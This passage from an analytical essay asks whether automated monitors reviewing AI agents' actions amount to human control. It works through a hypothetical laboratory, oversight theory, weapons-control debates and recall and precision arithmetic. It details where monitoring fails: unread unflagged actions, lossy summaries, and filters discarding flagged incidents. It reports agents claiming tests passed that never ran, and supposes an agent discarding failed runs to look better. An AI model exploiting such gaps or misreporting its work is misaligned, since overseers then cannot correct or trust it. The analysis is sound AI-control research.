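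A reviewer who reads a flagged action after it has taken effect can still undo what is reversible and change what happens next. The ability to change what happens next is easy to lose. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant discussed exercises with 159 students. The tutors read the anonymised conversations afterwards, marked what the assistant should have done differently, and had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before letting it affect students, so the feedback changed the assistant only once. The tutors disliked not seeing any effect of their work, and a redesigned interface did not remove their uncertainty about whether it mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude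 that a better interface cannot compensate when the overseer's corrections are not connected to the system's behaviour. If a reviewer in the laboratory can neither undo an action nor influence later ones, reading it is not control.

The remaining actions, which make up nearly all of the day's work, are unflagged. A low score from the monitor is enough for an action to be left alone, so no person makes that decision.

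| Decision | Who decides | When | Can people revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the monitor | Engineers | In advance | Fixed version: no. Revised version: yes, by halting and restarting the agents |
| Writing the monitor's instructions | Engineers, perhaps from a model's draft | In advance | Fixed: no. Revised: yes |
| Setting the threshold | Engineers at launch, and later the staff in the revised version | In advance | Fixed: no. Revised: yes |
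| Reading a flagged action held for approval | A reviewer | Before the action takes effect | Yes, until the reviewer releases it |
| Reading a flagged action already carried out | A reviewer | Afterwards | Only as far as someone can undo the action |
| Leaving an unflagged action alone | Nobody; the score settles it | As the agent acts | Fixed: no. Revised: only if staff find it in the random sample and can undo it |

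If the table is right, people contribute to an unflagged action only in advance or afterwards. A few possible exceptions are worth checking.

The laboratory could hold its 50 randomly chosen actions until somebody had read them. The reviewer would then decide whether those 50 went ahead, which would be a real but very small exception.

The power to halt all the agents is a more serious challenge. If someone in the revised version halts them at noon, that prevents all of the afternoon's actions, including thousands that the monitor would have scored as harmless. This is certainly control during use over the stream of actions as a whole, but it is not a decision about any particular action that went through at eleven. A guard who sees people walk through a door and doesn't stop them has allowed them through. The person on duty did not know that the eleven o'clock action existed, so not pressing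 the button did not allow it in the same sense, and Baum and Laux require an overseer to monitor consciously. The result therefore holds for single actions in both versions, although people in the revised version can also act on the whole stream as it runs.

Interventions that no person makes do not count as exceptions, even when they happen in time. Business Today describes how OpenAI's investigative agents decide whether a case needs human intervention. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a monitoring system can order a job terminated when it detects a problem. In both cases, people determined beforehand what the system would do. According to Anthropic, most of Claude Code's actions are allowed under a fixed list of harmless tools and the user's own rules, without being checked by the classifier. People contribute to those actions only by writing the list and the rules beforehand.

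What people can contribute afterwards depends on a record of what the monitor allowed. Claude Code has a screen where users can review recent decisions, but it lists only the actions that the classifier denied. Users who revise the rules from this list will find false alarms, which give them good reason to loosen the rules, but they won't find a harmful action that the classifier allowed unless they search the conversation for it. The fixed version of the laboratory has the same bias, since its reviewers see only flagged actions.

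### What counts as one process

Baum and Laux define gates, switches and overseers in relation to a process, and the laboratory can draw the boundaries of its process in more than one way.

If the process includes only the escalated actions, and the system holds each one for approval, the reviewer is a gate and sees every case. If the process includes all 100,000 actions, the same reviewer doing the same work is a switch, because nearly all the actions happen without them.

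The reviewer in the fixed version doesn't easily count as an overseer under either description. As a gate for escalated actions, the reviewer has excellent access to the process but is a working part of it. A reviewer described as a switch for all actions is in the right position to oversee them, but can monitor only the one action in 500 that the monitor selects. The reviewer could still qualify if the monitor flagged most of the dangerous actions, because reading those would substantially reduce the risk. That depends on the monitor's recall, the share of dangerous actions it flags, which nobody in the fixed version measures during operation.

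Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles. For example, the driver of an automated car can choose the destination and also take over the steering. They warn that combining the roles creates conflicts, including a tendency to defer to the machine, and suggest that somebody more independent should review the overall pattern when this is unavoidable. In the revised version of the laboratory, one person can approve held actions in the morning and study the random sample in the afternoon. Studying the sample is oversight of the whole process, and it requires information and powers that approving actions does not. It would be better still for a colleague to study the sample.

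A process can also include many actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model advances from research to use by employees, and again before release to the public. Within each stage, however, the model may take any number of actions that no person approves. Approval at a higher level than single actions can still be more than a formality. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of requests to run a particular command, but reject 39% of the plans that it presents for approval. Part of the difference is presumably that most commands are harmless, but people may also find a plan easier to judge.

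The right process to examine depends on what the person judging wants to know, not on any fact about the system. An organisation can truthfully say that a person approves every escalated action even if the monitor escalates only two actions a day, or none of the harmful ones. Someone asking whether people control the agents should treat all the agents' actions as the process, because any of them could cause harm.

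### Judging a case from the monitor's summary

The taxonomy treats how reviewers reach a judgement separately from their position. Judgement is complementary when the person and the system each produce their own assessment, and hybrid when the system's representations are part of the person's thinking. The test is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. The warehouse operator's judgement is complementary because they watch the robots on camera and could reach it independently. A surgeon's judgement is hybrid when they operate with an overlay that marks tissue boundaries and danger zones, because they could not see those boundaries without it. Many cases fall between the two.

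Hybrid judgement is a problem in oversight, though not in surgery, because an overseer is there to catch the system's mistakes, which takes some ability to reach conclusions that differ from the system's.

If a reviewer receives a flag with the complete record of the case, including the agent's instructions, its commands and their results, they can work out independently what happened and whether it was harmful. The reviewer then contributes complementary judgement about the case, although the monitor chose which case they would read. Suppose instead that the reviewer is given only three sentences written by the monitor, and learns from them that the agent deleted a log file after a failed run and may have been trying to hide the failure. The reviewer can agree or disagree with that interpretation, but has no other evidence from which to form their own. If the record is one click away, they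 could in principle judge the case independently, but with two minutes for each case they may seldom do so.

Summaries can leave out a great deal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions, drawing on a collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the report alone scored 0.2 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan relative to the log. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, but the log contained no sign that anyone had run them.

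The agents were reporting on their own work over whole sessions. A separate monitor that summarises one flagged action has far less to compress and no work of its own to describe, so these figures should not be applied to it. They do show that a fluent report can omit the information a reviewer would need to disagree with it.

A separate monitor helps only if it is independent of the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 published artifacts about agent systems and found only four that clearly showed the checker to be independent of the agent. A checker can share an agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, context or evidence. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, reads the same file of project instructions as the agent, so a prohibition written once applies to both, but a mistake in the file could also mislead both. A human reviewer can lose much of their independence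 too, if they receive a compressed summary from the agent under review.

Giving people more detail does not automatically restore their independent judgement. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who saw an agent's steps listed with summaries in between missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

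A reviewer's judgement can also become hybrid gradually. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked for a long time with a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The clinician comes to recognise danger in the system's terms, even when overruling it. A reviewer who has read only flagged actions for a year may likewise have learned what a harmful action looks like mainly from the monitor. If this reviewer then reads the random sample, they may miss the same cases as the monitor, for the same reasons. The 50 random reviews in the revised version would be more useful if the reviewers worked from the original records, wrote down a verdict before seeing any score, and did not spend the rest of the week reading flagged actions.

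## Arguments for and against counting delegated checks as human control

Nobody decides on an unflagged action when it happens, so people control it only if their earlier choices or later corrections can count as control. There are four main arguments on each side.

### Software carries out decisions that people made

The simplest argument in favour comes from ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which does not treat its blog posts as policy. The essay is about autonomous weapons, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

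1. People write the software that runs an autonomous system.
2. Unless something malfunctions, that software determines everything the system does.
3. So the system carries out a procedure that people defined, and people control it through that procedure whether or not anyone is watching.

On this view, an armed force that uses an autonomous weapon chooses to rely on a procedure that a person defined earlier instead of having a person decide during the attack. It does not hand the decision to a machine. Whoever activates the weapon still makes a decision, though it may be more like setting a policy than choosing a target. Likewise, a laboratory that sets a threshold before launch would be making one general decision about 100,000 actions a day.

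*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay on the law and security forum Just Security, gives this view some support. It divides human control among the developers who choose the training data, the commanders who decide where and for how long a weapon may operate, and the operators who watch it. Operators may have the least control, because they get tired, trust the machine too much or cannot keep up with it. A commander's limits on area, time and type of target can achieve more than a last-minute intervention. But the essay warns against assuming that people have control at some stage when in practice they may not.

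The argument from software is too broad. If people control a program because they wrote it, then every program is under human control, including one that nobody can stop any more. The argument would not distinguish between the fixed and revised versions of the laboratory, or between either of them and a laboratory with no monitor. The ICRC essay avoids this result by setting a stricter standard for *meaningful* control. People must take whatever human or technical measures are needed for the operation to follow the commander's intent and the law, and they may rely on autonomy only as far as someone can show that it follows both. This standard is sensible, but a system does not meet it just because people wrote its software.

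A trained monitor raises a further difficulty because nobody wrote the rules it uses to score actions. People chose its training data, instructions and threshold. The essay allows for systems that learn, since people also write the learning procedure. One commenter objected that programmers cannot anticipate what a machine will learn, and a reply conceded that developers would have to constrain the learning and verify the result, as with any other program. But when a monitor scores a destructive action as harmless, it may not have broken any rule that somebody wrote, so it is unclear whether this counts as a malfunction.

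### Managers control work they never see

Organisations delegated work long before they had AI, and few people would say that a director controls only what happens in the director's own office. This suggests a second argument:

1. A manager can control work without watching it, by setting goals and limits beforehand and assessing the results afterwards.
2. A laboratory can set goals and limits for its agents, and a monitor can report on their work.
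3. So the laboratory can control agents that nobody watches.

Baum and colleagues find versions of this idea in three fields. In engineering, Sheridan's theory of supervisory control says the supervisor of an automated process has five tasks: planning the work, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder, so more of the supervisor's contribution comes from planning and learning. In management, Peter Drucker advised managers to agree on goals and constraints with subordinates, then let them work on their own until it is time to assess performance. Economists study the same relationship as one between a principal and an agent who knows more about the work. The principal limits what the agent may do and requires reports.

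Reports can be wrong, however. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company, which does not decide how its drivers steer or unload but can get its parcels delivered on time by choosing the routes and paying a bonus for deliveries. Suppose the company counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans the barcode at the address. A driver could scan the parcel and keep it, and the company's records would show it as delivered. The customer would presumably complain. In the fixed version of the laboratory, nobody would complain about an unflagged action unless a colleague happened to notice the damage.

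A manager controls unseen work only if the reports on it have some connection to the facts. People who manage agents can sometimes avoid relying on reports for the most important decisions. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the operator left the coding and much of the technical review to agents, but personally decided what entered production and what became part of the project's lasting context. The operator also kept production data out of the agents' reach. This looks like good management, and it did not require reading every line. But adding another reviewing agent only moved part of the oversight problem, because the operator then had to judge what evidence that reviewer had and how much authority it deserved. A laboratory that adds a monitor has to judge the same things about the monitor.

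### Setting the terms in advance and revising them

Baum and colleagues turn the practice of good managers into a theory they call anticipatory oversight. Their opening example is an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, because their requests come at short notice and clash with older commitments. The leader would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Having the leader approve every refusal would defeat the purpose of the agent, while occasional checks of overall figures may be too late or too coarse.

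Their argument can be put like this:

1. Some of the harm that agents do lies in a pattern of many actions, each of which is defensible by itself.
2. An agent can avoid such patterns only if someone has set the standards for judging them before it acts.
3. A person who sets these standards, inspects what the agent did and revises the standards can change how the agent behaves while it is in service.
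4. So that person can oversee the agent in use, including actions they never see.

Baum and colleagues call the written standards a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, which in the laboratory might look like this:

- **Purposes:** what the agents should find out, and which goal comes first if two conflict.
- **Limits of authority:** which data and tools they may use, and which they may not touch.
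- **Considerations:** reasons to weigh where the limits do not settle a case, such as that staff can repeat a failed run but cannot replace lost original data.
- **Escalation triggers:** conditions under which an agent must hand over to a person. The monitor's threshold would be one of these.

Many of the reasons come from the role of the person in charge. For example, leading a research group comes with a duty to supervise students. Baum and colleagues can therefore answer the worry that the reasons a system tracks may belong to nobody in particular. The system tracks the reasons of whoever holds that role.

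Oversight then proceeds in a cycle. In the specification phase, the person writes the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated runs. In the operation phase, the agent works while its training, technical restrictions and outside safeguards such as a monitor keep it to the agenda. In the inspection phase, the person compares the agent's record with the agenda. They may discover standards they held but had not written down, as the group leader did about students. They may also find cases where the agenda did not settle which consideration mattered more, or decisions to which other people could reasonably object. They then revise the agenda to account for what they found. The cycle can repeat within one working session, or over months for broader questions.

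For the cycle to work, the agenda has to express reasons and their exceptions, not just list rules. The person has to be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, so a system that produced a million justifications nobody could read would fail. Revisions also have to reach the agent reliably and in time, which is what the revisability test is meant to ensure.

The revised version of the laboratory follows this cycle, but inspecting 50 single actions out of 100,000 would seldom reveal a pattern in one agent's work. For example, an agent might repeatedly discard unsuccessful runs as faulty, giving a plausible reason each time. Its results would look better than they are, and the sample would probably miss the pattern. It would help if staff used some of the 50 reviews to read one agent's record from beginning to end.

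Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They do not extend it to oversight that is shared by several people or run by an institution, and oversight at a laboratory is usually both. They regard anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention during operation, not a replacement for it. They think that present systems appear not to meet their conditions in any demanding sense, and they cite tests in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. They conclude that a high-risk deployment should wait if the conditions are necessary for it and nobody can meet them yet. A laboratory can therefore use the theory to work out what overseeing unseen actions would require, but not as evidence that it already oversees them.

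### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues begin from a definition. To be in control is to be able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. They separate the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them. In the laboratory, the organisation is the entity, and the agents, the monitor and the staff together make up the system. The argument is then:

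1. An entity is in control if it can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.
2. This has four requirements: setting and resetting goals, a working control loop, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts whose goals fit those of the whole.
3. A monitor can help an organisation meet these requirements.
4. So an organisation that delegates its checks to a monitor may be in control, and may have more control than it would without one.

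A control loop repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes. The monitor does most of the laboratory's sensing and, by letting low-scoring actions through, much of its deciding. The requirement that a controller have enough capacity comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. A heating system, for example, must be powerful enough for a blizzard, but it must also measure the temperature often enough. Even with a powerful heater, it would fail if its thermostat took only one reading a year.

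People who can read 200 of 100,000 actions are in a similar position. The monitor greatly improves their sensing but not their capacity to respond. If something goes wrong and 5,000 flags arrive in one day, most will have to wait for review. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. A laboratory with a halt switch could respond to a problem by using it, but won't if staff never feel free to press it.

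On their account, control is relative to an entity and a level. A shepherd with a dog can control a flock without controlling each sheep. Similarly, the laboratory may control its research programme while its reviewers control only flagged actions and nobody controls a particular unflagged action. It could therefore be true both that the laboratory is in control and that the reviewers are not.

It is less clear that this definition answers the original question. Chin and colleagues say their account does not require people to have control over AI systems, because it concerns whether people can still achieve what they care about. A laboratory whose agents reliably do useful work might therefore count as being in control for now, even if it could not restrain them if they stopped doing that work. This would hardly reassure someone worried about the agents.

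A monitor can also weaken the requirements for human control that it is meant to support. Chin and colleagues point out that AI systems that select information can distort people's view of the world, and that facial recognition errors have led to wrongful arrests. If a monitor hides actions that would have shown staff that the agents' goals needed changing, staff are less able both to sense what the agents are doing and to reset their goals.

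### The particular situation

The oldest objection to all of this is that control belongs to the moment of action:

1. Whether an action is acceptable can depend on facts that arise after people have written the rules.
2. Nobody can write rules that cover all such facts.
3. So a person has to judge each action in its own situation, at the time.

In Asaro's 2019 statement, ICRAC took this position and warned that the complexity of military planning could hide the need for people to assess every target.

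Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 report for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, gives examples that favour the objection. The conditions that justified launching a weapon may change during a long search for targets. The British Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself inside an area an operator had chosen. A version that worked only in this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser. Limiting the search area was evidently not enough for that campaign. Agents that work for days without a person face the same problem of changing conditions, though usually with much less at stake.

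Even if somebody or something must check the situation, it may not have to be a person. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that if two runs leave exactly the same record but only one has departed from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record cannot classify both correctly. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. For example, when the agent deletes old data after a colleague's backup has failed, the deletion looks the same as a harmless one if the record does not mention the backup. A human reviewer who reads only that record cannot tell the difference either. The reviewer and the monitor both need outside information, which could come from the colleague or from an automatic check of the backup.

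How often such checks are needed depends partly on how reliable the agent is. Suppose each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, provided that the earlier steps were correct. Then *L* steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least *p* to the power *L*. If that figure must not fall below a target τ, the checks can be at most this many steps apart:

*L*\* = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down.

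With *p* = 0.95 and a target of 50%, Li and colleagues get an interval of 13 steps between checks. Even with *p* = 0.999, a laboratory that wanted 99% assurance between checks would have to check every 10 steps. Each laboratory would have to measure *p* for its own agents and tasks. The formula gives only a guaranteed minimum, so an agent that repairs its own mistakes may do better.

Li and colleagues also show that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will keep its goal forever. This does not rule out a proof about a particular program, but they conclude from it that checks must continue during operation. They would let models that people have validated do much of the checking, but people would keep the authority to set and revise goals.

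The objection is therefore a good reason to run checks during operation and to bring outside information into them. But it needs another premise to show that a person must make each judgement. For weapons, that premise may be the moral weight of attacking people, but this doesn't apply to most of what the laboratory's agents do.

### The monitor selects what people see

Dahlmann and Dickow's doubt about military filters leads to another objection. In the fixed version of the laboratory, actions go ahead unread unless the monitor flags them, so the monitor seems to make the decisive judgement about nearly every one.

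People chose the monitor and the threshold, which supports counting the monitor's checks as human control. But the threshold mainly determines how many actions the system flags, while the model determines which ones. Two monitors that each flagged 200 actions a day could send reviewers quite different cases, and the people who set the threshold would not have chosen either set.

A better reply is that selection by a machine does not always deprive people of control. On a scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt from Noel Sharkey, a weapon that suggests several targets and lets a person choose among them has the second-highest level of human control, although a program has selected everything the person sees. But omissions have different consequences in the two cases. When the weapon's program leaves out a target, the armed force misses an opportunity to attack, whereas a harmful action that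 the laboratory's monitor leaves out goes ahead without human review.

The laboratory can change this for some actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends considering which outcomes AI systems should evaluate and which people should evaluate directly. If every deletion of original data had to wait for a person's decision, whatever score the monitor gave it, the monitor would no longer decide those cases. The objection is still largely correct for the remaining actions, because the random sample gives each one only a very small chance of reaching a person.

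### What a model does not share with staff

This objection is a direct answer to the comparison with managers, and it comes from Baum and colleagues, who otherwise defend oversight in advance:

1. Managers can leave staff unwatched because they share professional training and unwritten knowledge with them, and can clear up misunderstandings in conversation.
2. None of this is reliably available with an AI agent.
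3. So the fact that delegation works among people does not show that it will work with agents.

The same doubt applies to a monitor. A manager can ask an employee whether they see why something matters, and the answer is usually some indication of how the employee will act. A model may answer the same question very well, but its behaviour may not change. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models did well on neatly prepared moral problems but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features from a mass of other details. A monitor has to pick them out in this way, because an agent's working record consists mostly of other details.

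The objection is strongest against Drucker's picture of delegation. Economists assumed that the principal's and agent's interests might differ, which is why the principal needs limits and reports, but they did not assume that the two understood each other. They also rely on incentives, though, and a bonus that persuades a driver to deliver on time will have no effect on an AI monitor. Baum and colleagues replace conflicting interests with misalignment and drift, and want people to write down what staff would pick up from colleagues.

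Laboratories can also test models in a way that employers cannot test staff. A laboratory can run its monitor on a thousand old cases, change one sentence in the instructions, and run it on the same cases again. This testing may make up for some of what people get from talking to each other, though it covers only the cases someone thought to include.

### Records without control

Baum and colleagues raise the problem of "oversight theatre" as an objection to their own theory. An organisation can write an agenda, log every inspection and document each revision without affecting what its agents do. Outsiders, and sometimes the organisation's own managers, judge mainly by these records, so they may see human control where there is none.

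This objection implies only that records of delegated checks are weak evidence of control, whereas the others imply that such checks cannot be control at all. Baum and colleagues reply that their theory cannot prevent the illusion but makes it easier to recognise. An agenda that gives reasons is harder to produce as a formality than a checklist is, and reading whole courses of action differs from filling in an inspection form. A person also has to answer for the outcome even if all the forms are in order.

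That last safeguard can produce what *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls a "moral crumple zone", where people absorb the liability without having meaningful control. The paper suggests building some friction into the review so that people don't let flagged decisions through without evaluating them carefully.

### Control that varies with the task and setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue against applying one rule to every case. They think the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack is too permissive, especially where civilians are present. But they also think that requiring the same close control over every weapon would be too restrictive, because it could rule out anti-rocket defences that hardly anyone considers unlawful.

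They focus instead on the purpose of human control, which they say should act as a fail-safe when the weapon goes wrong, make it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. The level of control needed for these purposes depends on what the weapon is doing, where it is and how it works. Their scale has five levels, and the table's right-hand column gives the nearest equivalents in the laboratory.

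| Level | Weapon | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An engineer carries out the action |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | An agent offers options and an engineer picks one |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | The system holds a flagged action until a reviewer approves it |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it | Staff watch an agent work and can halt it |
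| 5 | A program attacks on the basis of goals that people set earlier | An unflagged action goes ahead in the fixed version |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default, with exceptions set by if-then rules. Level 3 may be enough if people identified the target during planning, or if the weapon operates where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas. Level 4 is acceptable only for defensive weapons. Level 5 does not count as meaningful control unless the limits of time and space are so tight that a person has clearly chosen the target. For example, an operator may fire several missiles at a particular line of tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Abilities that make a weapon less predictable, such as learning or swarming, always count in favour of more human control.

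The laboratory could write similar rules, requiring a person to check any action that would alter original data or affect anyone outside the laboratory, but relying on the monitor's score when the agent is working on disposable copies in a closed environment. Li and colleagues sort AI tasks similarly. If a machine can check every result against a specification, people may only need to review the specification and the checker. If only samples can be checked, people have to design the audits. Long tasks need checks before any irreversible step, and people keep the authority to set goals and give formal approval. One agent's work can fall into several of these categories at once.

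A laboratory could not simply adopt the levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend for attacks that may kill people. They treat the use of a learning system as a strong reason for Level 1 or 2. The laboratory's agents are learning systems, so people would have to choose nearly all of the 100,000 actions themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini's method suits a laboratory better than their levels do, but they expect states to agree on the exceptions internationally. A laboratory would write its own exceptions and would save money by making them generous.

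### Words, facts and values

One way to find out whether a disagreement is about the word "control" is to stop using the word. Suppose both sides know how many harmful actions the monitor misses, what the staff can see, and who can halt the agents. Someone who accepts the argument from software will still say the fixed version is under human control, and ICRAC would presumably still deny that a weapon run in the same way is. If they expect the same things to happen, this part of their dispute is verbal. Asaro made it a matter of definition, which no measurement could count against, when he remarked that states which wanted genuine human control would, by definition, not be using autonomous weapons. Chin and colleagues also use "control" to mean achieving one's goals, while many people who worry about AI use it to mean being able to restrain the machine.

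Even if people stop using the word "control" and agree on all the facts, they may still disagree about whether a person *ought* to make a certain decision. The ICRC essay suggests treating arguments from human dignity and public conscience as possible grounds for a separate requirement of human involvement, not as part of the question of control. This would also help the laboratory, which could require a person to approve any action that affects people outside it, without first settling what control means.

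Much of the rest is factual, and a laboratory could test it on its own agents.

| Disputed claim | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The monitor carries out the procedure that people intended | Write down how staff want it to score a set of new cases, then compare its scores |
| The monitor's reports reflect the work | Compare a sample of reports with the files and data that the agents changed |
| Revising the rules changes what the agents do | Run the same tasks before and after a revision |
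| The system has enough capacity for a bad day | Hold a drill with ten times the usual number of flags |
| Rules written earlier miss new situations | Have colleagues who did not write the rules stage unfamiliar cases, and count how many reach a person |
| The choice of model determines what people see | Run a second monitor that flags equally many actions, and compare the two lists |
| Explaining a reason to the monitor does not change its judgement | Explain why a type of action matters, then test the monitor on cases unlike those in the explanation |
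| Inspections exist only on paper | Pick findings from the past year and look for a changed rule, then for changed behaviour |

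## Calculating how many harmful actions reach a person

Reviewers can stop a harmful action only if it reaches them. How often that happens depends on how common harmful actions are, how well the monitor picks them out and how many actions staff can read. The calculation for the laboratory with 100,000 actions a day uses illustrative inputs that do not describe any real agents or monitor. A real laboratory would not know how many of its agents' actions were harmful, which is why it would want a monitor.

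### One day of flags

Suppose that 10 of the day's 100,000 actions are harmful, so the base rate (the share of all actions that are harmful) is 0.01%. If the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
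| All | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The engineers set the threshold where they expected about 200 flags a day, but they get about 1,000. Nearly all the actions are harmless, so even a 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that at this rate, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms.

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, then

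precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

For the laboratory this comes to 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%. A reviewer has to open about 112 flags for each harmful action.

Staff who read 200 randomly chosen flags a day will therefore find about 1.8 harmful actions a day. Without the monitor, if they read 200 randomly chosen actions a day, they would find 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days. The monitor increases the number they find about ninetyfold. As long as harmful actions are rare, this factor is roughly the recall divided by the false alarm rate, so it would barely change if there were one harmful action a day instead of ten.

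Even so, about eight of the ten harmful actions never reach a person. The monitor misses one, and nobody reads the flags on the other seven. If the system holds every flagged action for approval, those seven do not take effect, but neither do some 800 harmless actions, and the queue grows by 809 a day. The laboratory would soon have to release the queued actions or stop work. If flagged actions instead proceed unless someone stops them, all seven take effect.

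The eight-in-ten figure, which a critic of the arrangement could quote, is more relevant to control than the ninetyfold improvement, because it describes what people in this laboratory can stop. The ninetyfold improvement, which a defender could quote, is also correct, but it compares them with people who could stop almost nothing.

Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either. The monitor in the table classifies about 99.0% of actions correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would get 99.99% right, because it would be wrong only about the ten harmful actions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends instead reporting recall at the chosen false alarm rate, with separate counts of hits and errors for each type of case.

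### Fewer false alarms, or a better reading order

Reducing false alarms would help this laboratory much more than improving the monitor's recall, because false alarms use up the review capacity. With perfect recall, the monitor would flag the one harmful action it now misses, but if the false alarm rate stayed at 1%, staff reading 200 flags at random would find 2.0 harmful actions a day instead of 1.8. If recall stayed at 90% and the false alarm rate fell to 0.2%, there would be only 209 flags, and staff would find 8.6 harmful actions a day.

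The laboratory could also hire more reviewers. Reading all 1,009 flags at two minutes each would take about 34 hours a day, the work of four to five people, and all nine flagged harmful actions would then reach a person. That is about five times as much work as 200 reviews, but far less than reading everything, which would take 400 people.

With the same staff and the same monitor, the laboratory can raise the threshold until it gets about 200 flags. Staff can then read every flag, so the number of harmful actions they see is ten times the recall at the new threshold. Recall will fall, since some harmful actions score only a little above the old threshold. But unless it falls from 90% to below 18%, staff will still see at least as many harmful actions as they would by reading 200 of the 1,009 flags at random.

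How far recall falls depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart to give 90% recall at a 1% false alarm rate, recall would be about 76% at the threshold that produces 200 flags, and staff would see 7.6 harmful actions a day. Recall could be lower with real scores. For example, if the agents often run harmless clean-up jobs that delete hundreds of files, these jobs may take most of the highest scores and push harmful actions out of the top 200. In one experiment, escalating selected cases to people, rather than overseeing everything, raised recall by about 15% at a 1% false alarm rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly warns that this gain may not persist at another threshold.

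Reading the highest scores first has almost the same effect as raising the threshold, because staff read the same 200 actions. In the fixed version, staff cannot change the threshold, but they could still sort the queue. The two methods differ mainly in timing, because a threshold applies to each action as it arrives, whereas nobody knows which 200 scores are the day's highest until the day ends. By then, many of the actions will have taken effect unless the system held them.

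Sorting the queue by score can also hide one kind of harmful action completely. If the monitor always scores that kind just above the threshold, it will be at the bottom of the queue every day and nobody will read an example. If staff read flags at random, each flag has about a one in five chance of being read. Staff can also estimate the precision of the flags as a whole, which they cannot do from the top of the queue alone. It is probably best to use most of the 200 reviews on the top of the queue and a few on flags drawn at random from the rest.

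### Losses between the flag and the reviewer

AI companies have far more flags per reviewer than this laboratory. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures. Its authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and their monitors. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The company reports that its monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues infer that people read no more than about one transcript in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

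If people chose those 50 flags at random, their reading would be close to useless for catching particular harms. They don't. Further automated stages discard most of the flags and summarise what is left, so the chance that a harmful action reaches a person is a product of several shares:

coverage × recall × share that survives the filters × share of the remainder that people read.

In the laboratory, the first and third terms are both 1 because the monitor reads every action and nothing filters the flags. With 200 random reviews, the share of harmful actions that reach a person is 0.9 × 200/1,009, or about 18%.

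Anthropic measured some of these terms for its own system in April 2026, in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. One of its monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read. A second stage removed 95% of those flags, and a summarising tool then chose around 30 cases a week for a researcher. To test the second stage, Anthropic placed five transcripts from an internal exercise among a day's real traffic, and four came through. With only five cases, the true share of such transcripts that pass this stage could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

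On two occasions the model deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, which counts towards its recall, but reviewers never received them because the second stage filtered them out, probably because its filters concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators check how many flagged transcripts a company's filters discard before a reviewer sees them. It also warns that such findings can go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their monitoring.

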